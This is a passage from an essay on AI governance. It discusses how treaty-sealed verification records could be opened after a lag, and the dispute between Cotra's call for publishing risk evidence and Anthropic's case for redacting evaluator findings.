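When progress speeds up or slows down, one side or the other will want to change the lag. If an agreement allows a shorter lag for existing records, developers cannot rely on the original promise. If it shortens the lag only for new records, older records can, absurdly, open after newer ones. If the lag were cut from 12 months to five, a record sealed the day before the change would open about seven months later than one sealed the day after.

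Negotiators could instead agree on a formula from the start, such as one that ties the delay to how long open-weight models take to catch up. Both sides would argue about the measurements, but that may be easier than renegotiating the treaty. The formula would also need a fallback in case no workable delay remains, such as switching to verdicts from a trusted computer.

States should also open their records on the same day, so that neither can read the other's and then leave the agreement.

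### Does the public have to trust the verdict?

When inspectors see the evidence first, everyone else must rely on the inspectors' judgement until it is published. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra thinks companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that the immediate need is for much more concrete evidence.

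Cotra gives three reasons for making that evidence public. Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they mostly do through publications because private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Experts could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less by choosing a friendly one.

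A delay would weaken some of these benefits more than others. Safety methods from a year ago may not suit current models, and outside scientists would join the debate after companies had made their decisions. But late publication could still do a lot to keep evaluators honest, because an evaluator who knows that experts will check the evidence in a year has a reason to be careful now.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks after Cotra's essay, presents the developers' side. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computation and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

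Cotra accepts that evaluators must sometimes redact intellectual property, and notes that METR did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. So the disagreement is about how much to withhold. Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence in METR's assessment, and some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secrets.

A verdict based on undisclosed evidence is especially hard to trust when experts could interpret that evidence differently. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Readers could not examine the material and judge for themselves. Checking whether a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations requires much less judgement, because another inspector could repeat the calculation and should get the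 same answer. The public could more reasonably wait a year for the evidence behind that kind of check than for the evidence behind a broad risk assessment.
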